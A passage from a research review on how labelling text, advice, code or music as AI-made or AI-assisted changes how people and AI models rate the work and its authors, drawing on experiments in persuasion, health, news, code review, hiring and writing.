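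Zhu and colleagues found a far stronger label effect when they asked people to choose between a human text and an AI text. They report in their summary that raters favoured the text labelled as human "by a preference score of over 30%". That figure is roughly the relative increase over choices made without labels. For rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, for example, raters chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels and 64.8% with them, a rise of 16 percentage points, or about a third.

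These results are what we would see if about a third of raters always picked the text labelled as human and the rest ignored the labels. If a fraction f of raters follow the label and the others pick the human-written text with probability p, that text's share is f + (1 − f)p with correct labels and (1 − f)p with swapped ones. The difference between the two shares is f, and it was 32 to 37 points.

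Zhu and colleagues asked practical questions, such as which paragraph was more readable and which summary gave the most relevant information clearly. People had no obvious reason to look for self-expression in these texts. A label can therefore affect how people rate a text even when they are judging its usefulness.

### Persuasion, nutrition and news

The clearest null result is about political persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. One group read that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, another read that a human policy expert had written it, and a third was not told who wrote it. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

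The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. Those labeled as AI-written moved it 1.04 points less than those labeled as human-written, with a margin of error from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, give or take nearly two points. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, so inattention cannot explain these results.

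This result conflicts with the results for stories if we measure the label's effect in standard deviations, but not necessarily if we measure it as a share of the message's persuasive effect. The standard error of the average shift was 0.41 points, so individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.41 × √1,601 ≈ 16 points. A label effect as large as the one on stories, d = 0.24, would be about 4 points, which the main comparison rules out. But the AI label could still have removed up to 2.89 / 9.74, or 30%, of a message's persuasive effect relative to the human label without the experiment reliably detecting it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who did not believe the label, the gap between the AI and human expert labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance (p = 0.063). The label did make a difference among older participants, who moved 3.13 points less when the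 message was credited to AI than when it was credited to a human expert.

Gallegos and colleagues probably made a label effect harder to find by picking obscure policies, on which few people had strong views, and by describing both the AI and the human author as experts. The messages were also factual and logical, with errors corrected. Such arguments may persuade people whoever makes them, though a personal appeal from an AI might be less persuasive.

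König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, tested short texts about diets, supplements and snacks on 774 German adults. ChatGPT had written all of them. Half of the participants saw a note under the text saying so, and the others saw no source. On scales from 1 to 7, the two groups gave similar ratings:

| | No source | AI note | Cohen's d for the fall |
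|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 5.21 | 0.14 |
| Interest | 4.76 | 4.66 | 0.07 |
| Ease of understanding | 5.66 | 5.61 | 0.04 |
| Intention to follow the advice | 4.47 | 4.38 | 0.06 |
| Willingness to share | 3.61 | 3.65 | −0.03 |

None of these differences was significant, but most people seem to have missed the note. Only 41.5% of those shown the note remembered that the text had named a source, and 35% could say that the source was AI. If the note affected only that 35%, the 0.17-point fall in average trust would mean a fall of about 0.5 points among them (0.17 / 0.35). This is speculative, since the average fall may be due to chance and some people may have noticed the note but forgotten it by the end. Still, the experiment is better evidence about small notes under a text than about what people think of AI nutrition advice.

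The people who remembered a source were less willing to share the text than those who had overlooked it (3.34 against 3.83). But people with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify the source, so the two groups also differed in other ways. König and colleagues asked everyone to draft a message passing the information on to a friend. About half of the 569 people who did so had seen the AI note, but only 17 of the 569 mentioned AI, which suggests that a label can be lost the first time someone repeats the information.

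Evidence on news is plentiful but uneven. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, reviewed 47 studies of how audiences respond to AI in journalism. They did not pool the results, because the studies differed too much, but counted the direction of the effect of AI authorship wherever a study gave one:

| Outcome | Positive | None | Mixed or conditional | Negative |
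|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility (28 studies) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Trust (15 studies) | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

A count like this makes small effects look like no effect. The median sample was about 336 people, and an experiment with that many people split evenly between two labels would detect a penalty of d = 0.24 only about six times in ten. Low power does not explain the six positive results for credibility, however, because if readers consistently marked down AI news, chance would hardly ever produce a significant result in the opposite direction. Some of the reviewed studies compared different articles rather than different labels on the same article, so a few of the positive results may reflect better AI text. Others may reflect the topic, since readers sometimes see automation as efficient or objective for work such as routine reporting.

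The figures for trust are less favourable to AI. In this literature, *credibility* usually means how believable an article is, while *trust* means willingness to rely on a source. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that readers can accept an article as accurate and still object to a newsroom handing its work to a machine. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment on news, travel, health and jokes, the AI label made the creator seem less qualified but did not make the content seem less trustworthy.

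Very few of the 47 studies isolated the effect of telling readers that AI was involved. Only five gave a usable result on how disclosure affects credibility. Two found no effect, two found effects that depended on other conditions, and one found a positive effect.

### Medical advice

Medical advice is rated lower when credited to AI, at least compared with a doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, used four exchanges between a patient and an online health service, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. ChatGPT wrote the answers and a physician edited them. Across two experiments, 2,280 people read the same answers, credited to a physician, an AI, or an AI with a physician.

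In the first experiment, people rated the answers as more reliable (d = 0.28) and more empathetic (d = 0.27) when they thought a physician had written them than when they thought an AI had. The second experiment found the same in a sample representative of the UK population, and people were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI (d of at least 0.31). Answers credited to an AI working with a physician were rated no more reliable or empathetic than those credited to an AI alone. People found the answers equally easy to understand whoever they thought had written them.

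At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. About the same share did so when the answers were credited to a physician (19.3%) as when they were credited to AI (18.5%). This was the only choice in the experiment with any practical consequence for participants, though saving the link may show curiosity about the service rather than willingness to follow its advice.

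Reis and colleagues had no unlabelled group, so they cannot tell how much the AI label lowered ratings and how much the physician label raised them. Participants also judged advice given to someone else. A patient with a real symptom might be more suspicious of AI, or might be grateful for a quick answer.

Later work mostly agrees that crediting AI lowers ratings. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a preregistered survey experiment, people found advice more credible and more worth taking when it came from a licensed nurse than when it came from either of two AI sources. The content of the advice mattered more than its source. People gave more credence to intuitive recommendations than to counterintuitive ones from all three sources, especially when the risks were high.

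In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed mental health clinicians rated psychological advice without knowing who had written it. They guessed the author correctly about as often as chance would predict, and they rated the human and AI advice similarly for scientific quality and empathy. But they rated advice higher when they believed an expert had written it. As with the unlabelled poems and pictures, they may have credited experts with the advice they already liked.

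People can also rate a doctor lower for using AI when they have no advice to judge. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults thought a doctor less competent, trustworthy and empathetic if told that the doctor used AI, even for administration. Their average willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to between 3.15 and 3.32, depending on how the doctor used AI.

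### Why the results differ

The experiments that changed labels on practical text differ in several ways at once:

| Experiment | What people compared the AI label with | What people did | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | A human label on a rival text | Chose one of two texts | Large |
| Reis and colleagues | A physician | Rated answers from one source | Small to medium fall, except in ease of understanding |
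| Keenan and colleagues | A team of researchers | Rated one post | None detected on human-written posts |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A policy expert, or no label | Gave opinions before and after | None detected |
| Zhang and Gosline | No label | Rated texts from one source | None detected |
| König and colleagues | No label | Rated one text | None detected, though most missed it |

There is only poor evidence that people resist AI on subjective matters and accept it on factual ones. Zhu and colleagues found that the credited author changed ratings about as much for encyclopedia paragraphs and news summaries as for persuasive essays. Medical advice also counts against the idea, since it is mostly factual. Zhang and Gosline found the same pattern for advertisements, which largely listed a product's features, as for campaign messages.

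Whether the content feels personal may matter more. In the meta-analysis described in MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right*, people preferred humans for personal tasks even when the AI performed better. Reis and colleagues suggest that people may similarly doubt whether an AI takes a patient's circumstances into account. That doubt applies to a reply to one patient's question but not to a general text about snacks. However, no experiment here changed only how personal the advice was.

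What AI is compared with explains more of the pattern. Ratings for content credited to AI fall furthest below those for content credited to a physician or nurse, and are usually about the same as those for unlabelled content. König and colleagues cite a study of vaccination texts by Beckmann and colleagues, in which texts with an expert label were rated higher than those with an AI label or no label. Much of what looks like aversion to AI in medicine may therefore be respect for qualified people. Gallegos and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because they described the AI as an expert too and found little difference between it and the human expert. However, the comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because in the 2025 experiment on online content, a random sample of UK adults judged content less accurate with an AI label than with no label.

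Much of the size of Zhu and colleagues' result probably comes from making raters choose between two texts. A rater who finds the texts about equally good can use the labels to choose, but might give both five out of seven if they came separately. Horton and colleagues' experiments with pictures support this explanation, because labels had stronger effects when people saw human and AI work together. To test it for text, researchers could randomly assign people to rate one labelled text or choose between two, using the same material for both groups.

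A label could plausibly change what people say about a text without changing what they believe after reading it, but that difference does not neatly explain these results. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of political content do not necessarily predict whether it persuades them. Their study found no effect of the labels on opinion change, but participants also rated the message as equally accurate under every label. In the medical experiments, the label reduced people's stated willingness to act as well as their approval.

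The way a label describes the division of work may also matter. Keenan and colleagues' label described researchers as in charge, using AI as a tool and taking responsibility for the result, and it did not detectably lower ratings of human-written posts. The joint label in Reis and colleagues' second experiment described a doctor revising an AI chatbot's answers, and people trusted answers with that label no more than those credited to the chatbot alone. Reis and colleagues mention another study in which people trusted human and AI collaboration much more when they knew that a human would always make the decision. Using AI to draft an answer and checking an AI's answer may involve nearly the same work for a doctor, but patients may not see the doctor as equally responsible in both cases.

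## How is professional work judged when colleagues, managers or clients believe AI was used?

When people learn that a colleague used AI, they often think less of the colleague and sometimes less of the work. Their opinion usually drops less if they use AI themselves or if their organisation encourages it.

Ratings of the work and of the person who submitted it can change separately. Suppose a manager reads an excellent report and then hears that AI drafted it. The report is as useful as before, so the manager has no obvious reason to change its rating. But it is now weaker evidence that the employee can write a good report, so the manager may revise their opinion of the employee. A lower rating of the person therefore doesn't show that anyone has misjudged the work. In most experiments on AI use at work, evaluators were asked mainly about the person, and in some they had no work to look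 at.

### Code review

In *code review*, programmers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a shared program. They usually see who wrote the changes, and they increasingly see a note on whether AI helped.

Gai, Hou and Tu (2025), in *Competence penalty is a barrier to the adoption of new technology*, asked 1,026 engineers at a large Chinese technology company to review a snippet of Python code that another engineer had supposedly written, with or without AI. According to Dataconomy (2025), the study was preregistered and all reviewers saw the same code, but some were told its author was a woman and others that it was a man. Reviewers rated the author's competence 9% lower when they believed AI had helped, according to Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, wrongly reported the 9% as a fall in the rated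 quality of the code rather than the rated competence of the engineer.

Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, put this fall at d = −0.31, slightly larger than the fall in story ratings under an AI label in Raj and colleagues' experiments. Nearly all of it came from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. The ratings they gave fell by 0.46 standard deviations, while those given by adopters fell by only 0.02. Weighted by the 41% adoption rate, these figures give an overall fall of about 0.28, close to the reported 0.31.

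The penalty might persist even if everyone used AI. The engineers had chosen whether to adopt it, and some may have avoided it because they already thought that good programmers don't need help. Making them use it might not change their minds.

LeadDev reports that the penalty was 6% for male authors and 13% for female authors, and that men who did not use AI rated women who did 26% lower. Acar and colleagues also found a larger penalty for older workers. In HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, Gai attributes the penalty to people seeing help from technology as a sign that someone lacks competence. This could do more damage to people whose competence others already question.

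The gap between women and men is less certain than the overall penalty. If 9% corresponds to 0.31 standard deviations, the difference between 13% and 6% is about 0.24. With about 256 reviewers in each of the four groups, the standard error of that difference is roughly √(4/256) ≈ 0.125. This puts the gap at about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, though a more precise analysis could put it above. The 26% figure probably comes from only about 75 men under each label, so it could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

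In *Biases and differences in code review using medical imaging and eye-tracking* (2020), Huang and colleagues scanned the brains of software engineers as they reviewed patches (small changes to a program). According to Butler and colleagues' summary, the engineers rejected patches labelled as machine-made more often than those labelled as human-made, and acknowledged a bias against machines about three times as strong as their gender bias. The machine was supposed to have worked alone, so the engineers reviewing its patches were not judging a colleague's competence. The experiment also predates modern language models, and reviewers then had better reason to distrust a patch that no person had checked.

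### A company where almost everyone uses AI

Butler and colleagues ran an experiment at Microsoft in October and November 2025 in which 447 engineers each reviewed the same four code snippets, producing 1,788 reviews. Three of the snippets contained deliberate bugs. Each snippet came with a fictional author's name, picture and job title, either Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior). A short message described the change and ended with a statement that AI had or had not assisted with the code. Every engineer saw all four combinations of title and AI statement, randomly matched to the snippets.

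The AI statement had no detectable effect on any rating, including how reviewers rated the code, how lazy they thought the author was, and how willing they were to recommend the author for a job. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was d = −0.07 (p = 0.48).

A junior job title did lower ratings, by 0.18 standard deviations for the author's competence and 0.15 for the code itself. Reviewers thought the same code was of lower quality, less readable and less secure. But they did not leave more comments on it or become less willing to recommend its author for a job.

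The penalty that Gai and colleagues found at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 points on Butler and colleagues' competence scale. The margin of error for the Microsoft result runs from a fall of 0.13 points to a rise of 0.06, which rules out a penalty that large but not one nearly half the size. The Microsoft result also agrees well with the tiny effect among the Chinese company's adopters.

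However, Butler and colleagues did not check whether reviewers had noticed the sentence about AI. If only 45% noticed it and those reviewers penalised AI users by the full 0.28 points, the average fall would be 0.45 × 0.28 ≈ 0.13, which is just inside the margin of error. The only evidence that reviewers noticed is indirect and comes from optional written feedback, which mentioned AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the sentence and 7 of 236 comments on the rest. Some reviewers had clearly read the sentence, but we can't tell from the comments how many.

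Reviewers were also more likely to have the job title in mind when they rated the code. It stayed at the top of the screen beside the author's name and picture, while the AI statement was one sentence in the message below. The first question after each review asked for the author's level, and no question asked whether the author had used AI. Part of the contrast between the two labels may come from this difference in prominence. (Only 48% of the answers about the author's level matched the title on the screen. Butler and colleagues think many engineers answered with the level that the code seemed to deserve.)

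Butler and colleagues did not preregister the study, and all the participants worked for one company, which sells AI coding tools. The participants sent their answers to researchers at that company, so some may have hesitated to rate AI use poorly.

Two features of the design make the result more convincing. Each engineer saw code with and without AI help, and such comparisons strengthened the label effect in Horton and colleagues' experiments with pictures. Self-selection is also less of a problem than at the Chinese company, because 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code at least occasionally. Many of them must be people who would not have adopted AI if fewer of their colleagues had. So familiarity with AI, or working where its use is normal, probably reduces the penalty. A company could test this by giving AI tools to randomly chosen teams and having all its engineers review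 labelled code before and after.

### Laziness and hiring

Code reviewers can look at the code, but Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, tested what people infer from AI use when they know little else about a worker. Their four preregistered experiments had more than 4,400 participants (Dolan, 2025, *People who use AI may pay a social price*).

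In one experiment, 1,215 people read a short description of an employee who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated employees who used AI as lazier and as less competent, diligent and independent than employees who had other help or none. Getting help therefore does not by itself explain the lower ratings.

Reif and colleagues varied the employee's age, gender and occupation across 384 versions of the description and found the penalty regardless of all three. At the Chinese company, by contrast, the penalties were larger for women and older workers. Software engineering may differ from other occupations because most of its workers are men. But the gender gap in the code experiment was close to what chance could produce, so the findings may not really conflict.

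In another experiment, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others played the role of managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on the candidate's performance. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't use it either, while managers who used it frequently were more likely to choose the daily user.

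The engineers at the Chinese company who had adopted AI were indifferent to whether an author used it, but the frequent AI users in this experiment tended to prefer candidates who used it. They may have expected those candidates to do better, or they may have liked candidates who were similar to them. The experiment did not separate these explanations. A manager trying to earn more could have either reason, if people tend to think their own way of working is best.

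The last experiment showed that the task matters too. Its 1,006 participants evaluated candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI and others used conventional software. Participants who did not use AI thought the AI users were lazier, and this counted against them most for manual tasks. For digital tasks the penalty disappeared and people considered AI users slightly more suitable, so an employer can suspect that someone is a little lazy and still expect them to do the job well.

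Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, found that people criticised others far less for using AI on practical tasks, such as coding or organising schedules, than on tasks that maintain relationships. Everett's explanation is that using AI for a social task suggests the person made less effort and cares less about the task and what it represents.

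*Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, from the University of Florida, describes a survey in which 95% of professionals considered a supervisor's message professional when AI had given little help, compared with 69–73% when it had given a lot. Heavy use of AI also made supervisors seem less sincere and raised doubts about their leadership, particularly in messages of congratulation or encouragement. A majority still considered the heavily AI-assisted messages professional, so a message can do its practical job and still harm the sender's relationship with its readers.

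Participants in Reif and colleagues' experiments all judged strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker when evaluators already know the person, since a long record of hard work is much better evidence than the fact that someone used AI. Colleagues also see the results. *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) suggests that people react to what a coworker produces with AI as well as to the use of AI, and that their reaction depends on how closely their own tasks are linked to the coworker's. As AI use becomes standard, it also becomes weaker evidence that someone is lazy or less able. But even people who work together can respond badly to AI use. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* (2026) reports that people stigmatise coworkers who depend on AI and help them less.

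### Trust

Researchers often define *trust* as willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions. This differs from believing that the person is competent, because a client can think a designer is talented and still expect the designer to overcharge them.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested whether admitting to AI use lowers trust, in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people that covered communication, data analysis and art. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, disclosure lowered trust in professors by 16%, in firms by 18% and in designers by 20%. These figures can't be compared directly with the 9% fall in engineers' rated competence, because the experiments used different questions and scales.

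People who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Describing AI as "just a tool" did not prevent the loss of trust, as Schilke and Reimann explain in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*. Saying that AI had only proofread the work did not prevent it either, according to Butler and colleagues' summary. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the person admitted it, so keeping quiet is safer only if nobody finds out.

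People trusted an AI system working alone more than they trusted someone who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann think mixing human and AI work makes it unclear who is in control. In Reis and colleagues' medical experiments, adding a doctor to an AI did not reassure people either. At Microsoft, the label also described a person using AI, but reviewers showed no sign of marking that person down.

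Schilke and Reimann also disagree with Butler and colleagues about familiarity. When they pooled their experiments, the loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear. It also held among people who often used AI. The difference in the outcomes measured may explain part of the disagreement. Someone who uses AI every day knows that capable people use it too, and so has less reason to doubt a colleague's competence, but might still object when a professor uses it if students expect the professor's own judgement.

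In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann proposed that disclosing AI use makes a person's way of working seem less typical, which makes the person seem less committed to the job. In their account, this makes the work seem less authentic, meaning less representative of the person's own judgement, which lowers trust. They first looked for these concerns in people's written answers, then found the predicted pattern in an experiment and a replication.

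Schilke and Reimann randomly assigned only the disclosure, so their evidence for these steps has the same weakness as Raj and colleagues' evidence on authenticity in stories. Still, if the first step is right and people distrust AI users partly because using AI is unusual, that part of the penalty should fade as AI use becomes common. The lack of a penalty at Microsoft fits this prediction, and so do the effects of company policy in the next set of experiments.

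### Company policy

Meyers, Briker and Bigman reported the largest fall in trust in a 2026 article in *The Leadership Quarterly*. Five of their six studies were economic games in which people decided whether to trust someone, with real money at stake. In one experiment, managers trusted an employee 68% of the time if the employee had worked without AI and 24% of the time if the employee had used it, according to Tangermann's *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (2026).

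That is a fall of 44 percentage points, or about 0.9 in Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages. It is roughly three times the competence penalty at the Chinese company. But the figures come from a single experiment in which managers did not base their decision on the quality of the work. One fact about an employee can determine a manager's decision when the manager has little other information. A manager who has read the report, or worked with its author for years, would presumably give AI use less weight.

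In the sixth study, which is closer to ordinary working life, academic supervisors assessed real work by their graduate students. Blizovsky (2026), writing in Hebrew for the science site Hayadan, reports that the results were consistent across the studies.

Press accounts disagree about whether company policy removes the penalty for using AI. Tangermann writes that employees who use AI are trusted less even where employers actively encourage it. Blizovsky reports that managers still trusted AI users less when the company merely allowed AI, but that the penalty shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the company explicitly encouraged it. *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job* (Dolan, 2026) also reports that AI use harmed trust and career evaluations unless company policy encouraged it. The accounts may differ because a penalty can exist without being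 statistically significant.

Encouragement could help by changing what managers infer about an employee who uses AI. A manager may see AI use as a shortcut that more diligent colleagues avoid if the company only permits it, but as following instructions if the company asks everyone to use it. This would also help explain the Microsoft result, since engineers there said they were very comfortable with managers and colleagues knowing about their AI use.

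### Famous and unknown creators

Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment, conducted with Benegal and Vincent, that tested whether a good reputation protects a professional from the AI penalty or makes it worse. Reputation might protect them because people give the benefit of the doubt to someone with a record of success. It could also make the penalty worse, if people expect a famous artist's work to be entirely the artist's own.

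Participants heard a short piece of music, supposedly from the soundtrack of a forthcoming video game. Some believed that Hans Zimmer, the Academy Award-winning film composer, had written it, and others believed that a first-year music student had. In each group, some people also read that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology". The researchers then measured the composer's reputation and perceived competence, and how much credit people gave to the composer and to the AI.

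The AI statement harmed the reputations of both Zimmer and the student. Because of Zimmer's fame, people assumed he had relied less on AI than the student had. Carnevale suggests that the backlash depends on how much of the work people attribute to the AI. If so, Zimmer's reputation should have suffered less than the student's, yet Carnevale reports that his fame did not protect him. The experiment could not test this idea directly because it did not vary how much AI had contributed.

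A second experiment separated the penalty for disclosing AI use from any reward for avoiding it. Participants read about an advertising employee with a strong reputation for creativity. In different versions, the employee used AI for creative work, used it only for administrative tasks, avoided it on principle, or said nothing about it. Disclosing AI use harmed the employee's reputation. Saying that no AI was involved brought no benefit, and the employee's reputation was at least as good when they said nothing.

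In this experiment, disclosing AI use lowered ratings, but refusing to use AI did not raise them. The wording of the refusal may partly explain this. The employee said that creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences, which some participants may have agreed with and others may have found self-righteous. Participants may also have assumed that an employee who said nothing had not used AI. As that assumption becomes less safe, a credible statement that no AI was used could become more valuable.

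### Editing and drafting

Most of these experiments told evaluators only that someone had used AI. A client might care more about what the AI did, such as whether it corrected a freelancer's grammar or wrote the first draft. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) compared these two uses, measuring the rating of the writing and a decision about rewarding the writer.

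The researchers first paid 407 people online to write an argumentative essay or a short story of 200–250 words. Some writers worked alone. Others wrote their own text and had ChatGPT edit it, with the system set up not to add new content. A third group had ChatGPT write the first draft, then revised it by giving ChatGPT instructions or adding their own writing.

Another 786 people each rated six texts from one to five stars and said whether they would shortlist each text for a bonus payment to its author. Before rating each text, about half of them saw an accurate label describing how AI had been used, and the rest saw no label.

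Disclosing that ChatGPT had written the first draft lowered the ratings of both essays and stories (p < 0.001) and made raters less willing to shortlist the writers. Disclosing that ChatGPT had only edited the text had no reliable effect on essay ratings, but it lowered both ratings and shortlisting for stories. Telling raters that a writer had worked alone made no significant difference to the rating. The advertising employee was also judged more harshly for using AI, with no clear benefit from avoiding it.

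The essay results suggest that people give writers credit for their own part in joint work. Raj and colleagues found no such credit, but they told readers only that a person had used an AI model, so readers may have imagined that the AI wrote nearly everything. Li and colleagues told raters who had written the draft. The penalty for edited stories fits the idea that people want a creative writer's words to be the writer's own, but care more about the argument in an essay.

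These findings do not contradict Schilke and Reimann's finding that even AI proofreading lowers trust in the author, because Li and colleagues asked about the writing itself. An AI-edited essay may keep its full rating while its author loses some trust. Shortlisting falls between rating the work and trusting its author, because it rewards a person based on one piece of work.

### Who marks AI-assisted writing down

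Disclosing AI use also made raters disagree more about the same piece of writing, both for essays that ChatGPT had drafted (p = 0.004) and for stories it had edited (p = 0.005). Some raters evidently lowered their ratings a lot, while others hardly changed theirs. A small average penalty can therefore be a poor guide to how a freelancer's only client will react.

Li and colleagues found that raters less familiar with ChatGPT accounted for most of the penalty on AI-drafted texts, marking essays down by 0.39 stars and stories by 0.28. This agrees with the results from the Chinese company and with Reif and colleagues' hiring experiment. But for stories that ChatGPT had only edited, most of the penalty came from raters who knew ChatGPT well (0.26 stars). Those raters may have learned that AI editing changes more than it seems to, or the result may be due to chance. There are 24 comparisons (two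 rater characteristics, each split into high and low, for two kinds of text and three ways of writing), and about one of them should look significant by chance.

They also conclude that confident writers penalise AI use more than less confident writers do, but the evidence for this is thin for AI-drafted essays. Confident writers lowered their scores by 0.32 stars and less confident writers by 0.23. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so the difference could easily be chance.

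### Competing for a place at the top

Employers and clients usually choose only the best few candidates, so a modest penalty for using AI can greatly change who is chosen. Suppose 100 people write essays from AI drafts and 100 write alone. Within each group, the essays' average ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 stars, and the AI-assisted essays score 0.3 stars higher on average. About 15 of the best 20 essays will then be AI-assisted. If disclosing the use of AI lowers the AI-assisted essays' ratings by 0.3 stars, the two groups will be level and only about 10 of the best 20 will be AI-assisted. About a third of the AI users who would have been chosen will lose their places.

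Li and colleagues found this kind of change for essays. Disclosure reduced the share of AI-drafted essays in the top 10% and top 20%, and raised the share by people who had worked alone or used AI only for editing. It hardly changed the ranking of stories. Li and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was better at structuring an argument than at inventing a plot, so the AI-drafted stories had a smaller lead to lose. Disclosure also lowered the ratings of AI-edited stories, which would have helped keep the order the same.

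Writers who used AI drafts may have received higher average ratings than those who worked alone, even when their AI use was disclosed. This would not show that using AI was the better strategy, because the writers chose how to work, and those who chose AI may have differed from the others in ability or effort.

The rankings might change more in a real competition. In this experiment, each rater who saw labels read six texts produced in the same way, so nobody compared a disclosed AI draft with a text by someone who had worked alone. A client choosing between freelancers would often make that comparison.

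## Do AI systems that rate work also prefer human authors?

Schools, employers and publishers increasingly use AI for the first round of rating. Texas grades written answers in its school tests with an automated system trained to match human scorers, and the self-publishing platform Inkitt uses machine learning to find promising novels (Cheong, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Penalizing Transparency?*). Language models also screen job applications and review code. If authorship labels affect these ratings, disclosing AI use could lower an author's score before a person reads the work.

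In most experiments, AI models rate the same work higher when it is labeled as human-made. Results are mixed on whether these labels affect models' ratings more than people's.

### Choosing between two labelled texts

The largest effect comes from the experiment in which Haverals and Martin compared Queneau's *Exercises in Style* with GPT-4's versions. For each of 30 styles, 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of the two passages matched the style better. They saw no labels, correct labels ("Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4") or swapped labels. This is how often they chose GPT-4's passage:

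| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Swing from correct to swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

(*Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* is an earlier version of this study, so its 13.7 points are the same result and not a second one.)

Each of the 13 models had a larger swing than the people did. The models' preference was about as strong when the labels said only "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", so Queneau's fame doesn't explain it. The preference also persisted when the labels credited "an award-winning AI" and "a human". Only models took part in these follow-ups, so fame may still explain some of the swing among people.

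In a second study, 14 models each wrote all 30 exercises, and each judged every model's versions against Queneau's. Across 17,596 choices, they picked the AI passage 39.9% of the time with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped labels, a difference of 25.8 percentage points. The preference for text labeled as human is therefore not specific to comparisons with GPT-4's writing, though Queneau wrote all the human passages.

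In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, people's choices shifted about as much as the models' did here, so it would be too simple to conclude that models are 2.5 times as biased as people.

The models also had to explain their choices. Queneau's science-fiction version is full of invented alien words such as "vrxtz". Claude Sonnet 4 praised this vocabulary when the labels were correct and dismissed the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped. Swapping the labels changed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgements from the second study. In 96% of those cases, the model also reversed at least one argument, for example by using rule-following to support one passage and then the other. When the choice stayed the same, the model reversed an argument only about 1% of the time.

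These reversals don't prove that the label changed how the models interpreted the passages. The models gave their reasons after choosing, so they may simply have leaned towards the human label and then justified that choice.

One exercise banned the letter "e", a rule anyone could check, and GPT-4's attempt used it nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped. People chose it less often when the labels were swapped (6 of 33, compared with 12 of 31 when they were correct), although with so few people this could be chance.

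### Disclosure and the author's identity

Labels had a much smaller effect when evaluators rated a single text. Cheong and colleagues showed 1,970 people the same human-written health news article, varying the supposed author's race (Asian, Black or White) and gender (man, woman or non-binary). Half of the versions carried a note that AI tools had assisted the author. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced 2,520 ratings of the same versions.

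People and models both gave lower ratings when AI use was disclosed, by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The drop was 0.112 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.133 for Qwen.

The effect of disclosure depended on the author's identity only in the models' ratings. Without the AI note, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.137 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.133 points above men. With the note, these advantages largely disappeared, so disclosure lowered the favoured authors' ratings the most. Cheong and colleagues suggest that training had made the models over-correct in favour of marginalised groups and that the AI note disrupted this, but they did not test that explanation.

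The contrast with people is less certain than it looks. There were about 328 people for each combination of race and disclosure. If their ratings had a standard deviation of 1 point, the standard error of the difference between two racial groups' penalties would be

1 × √(4/328) ≈ 0.11 points.

An interaction as large as the models' would usually go undetected in the ratings by people. Some people also missed the information about the author, with 78% correctly recalling the race and 73% the gender. The models' ratings may vary less from one run to the next, which makes small differences easier to detect. But thousands of ratings of one article by two models are little evidence about other models or articles.

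### Health answers

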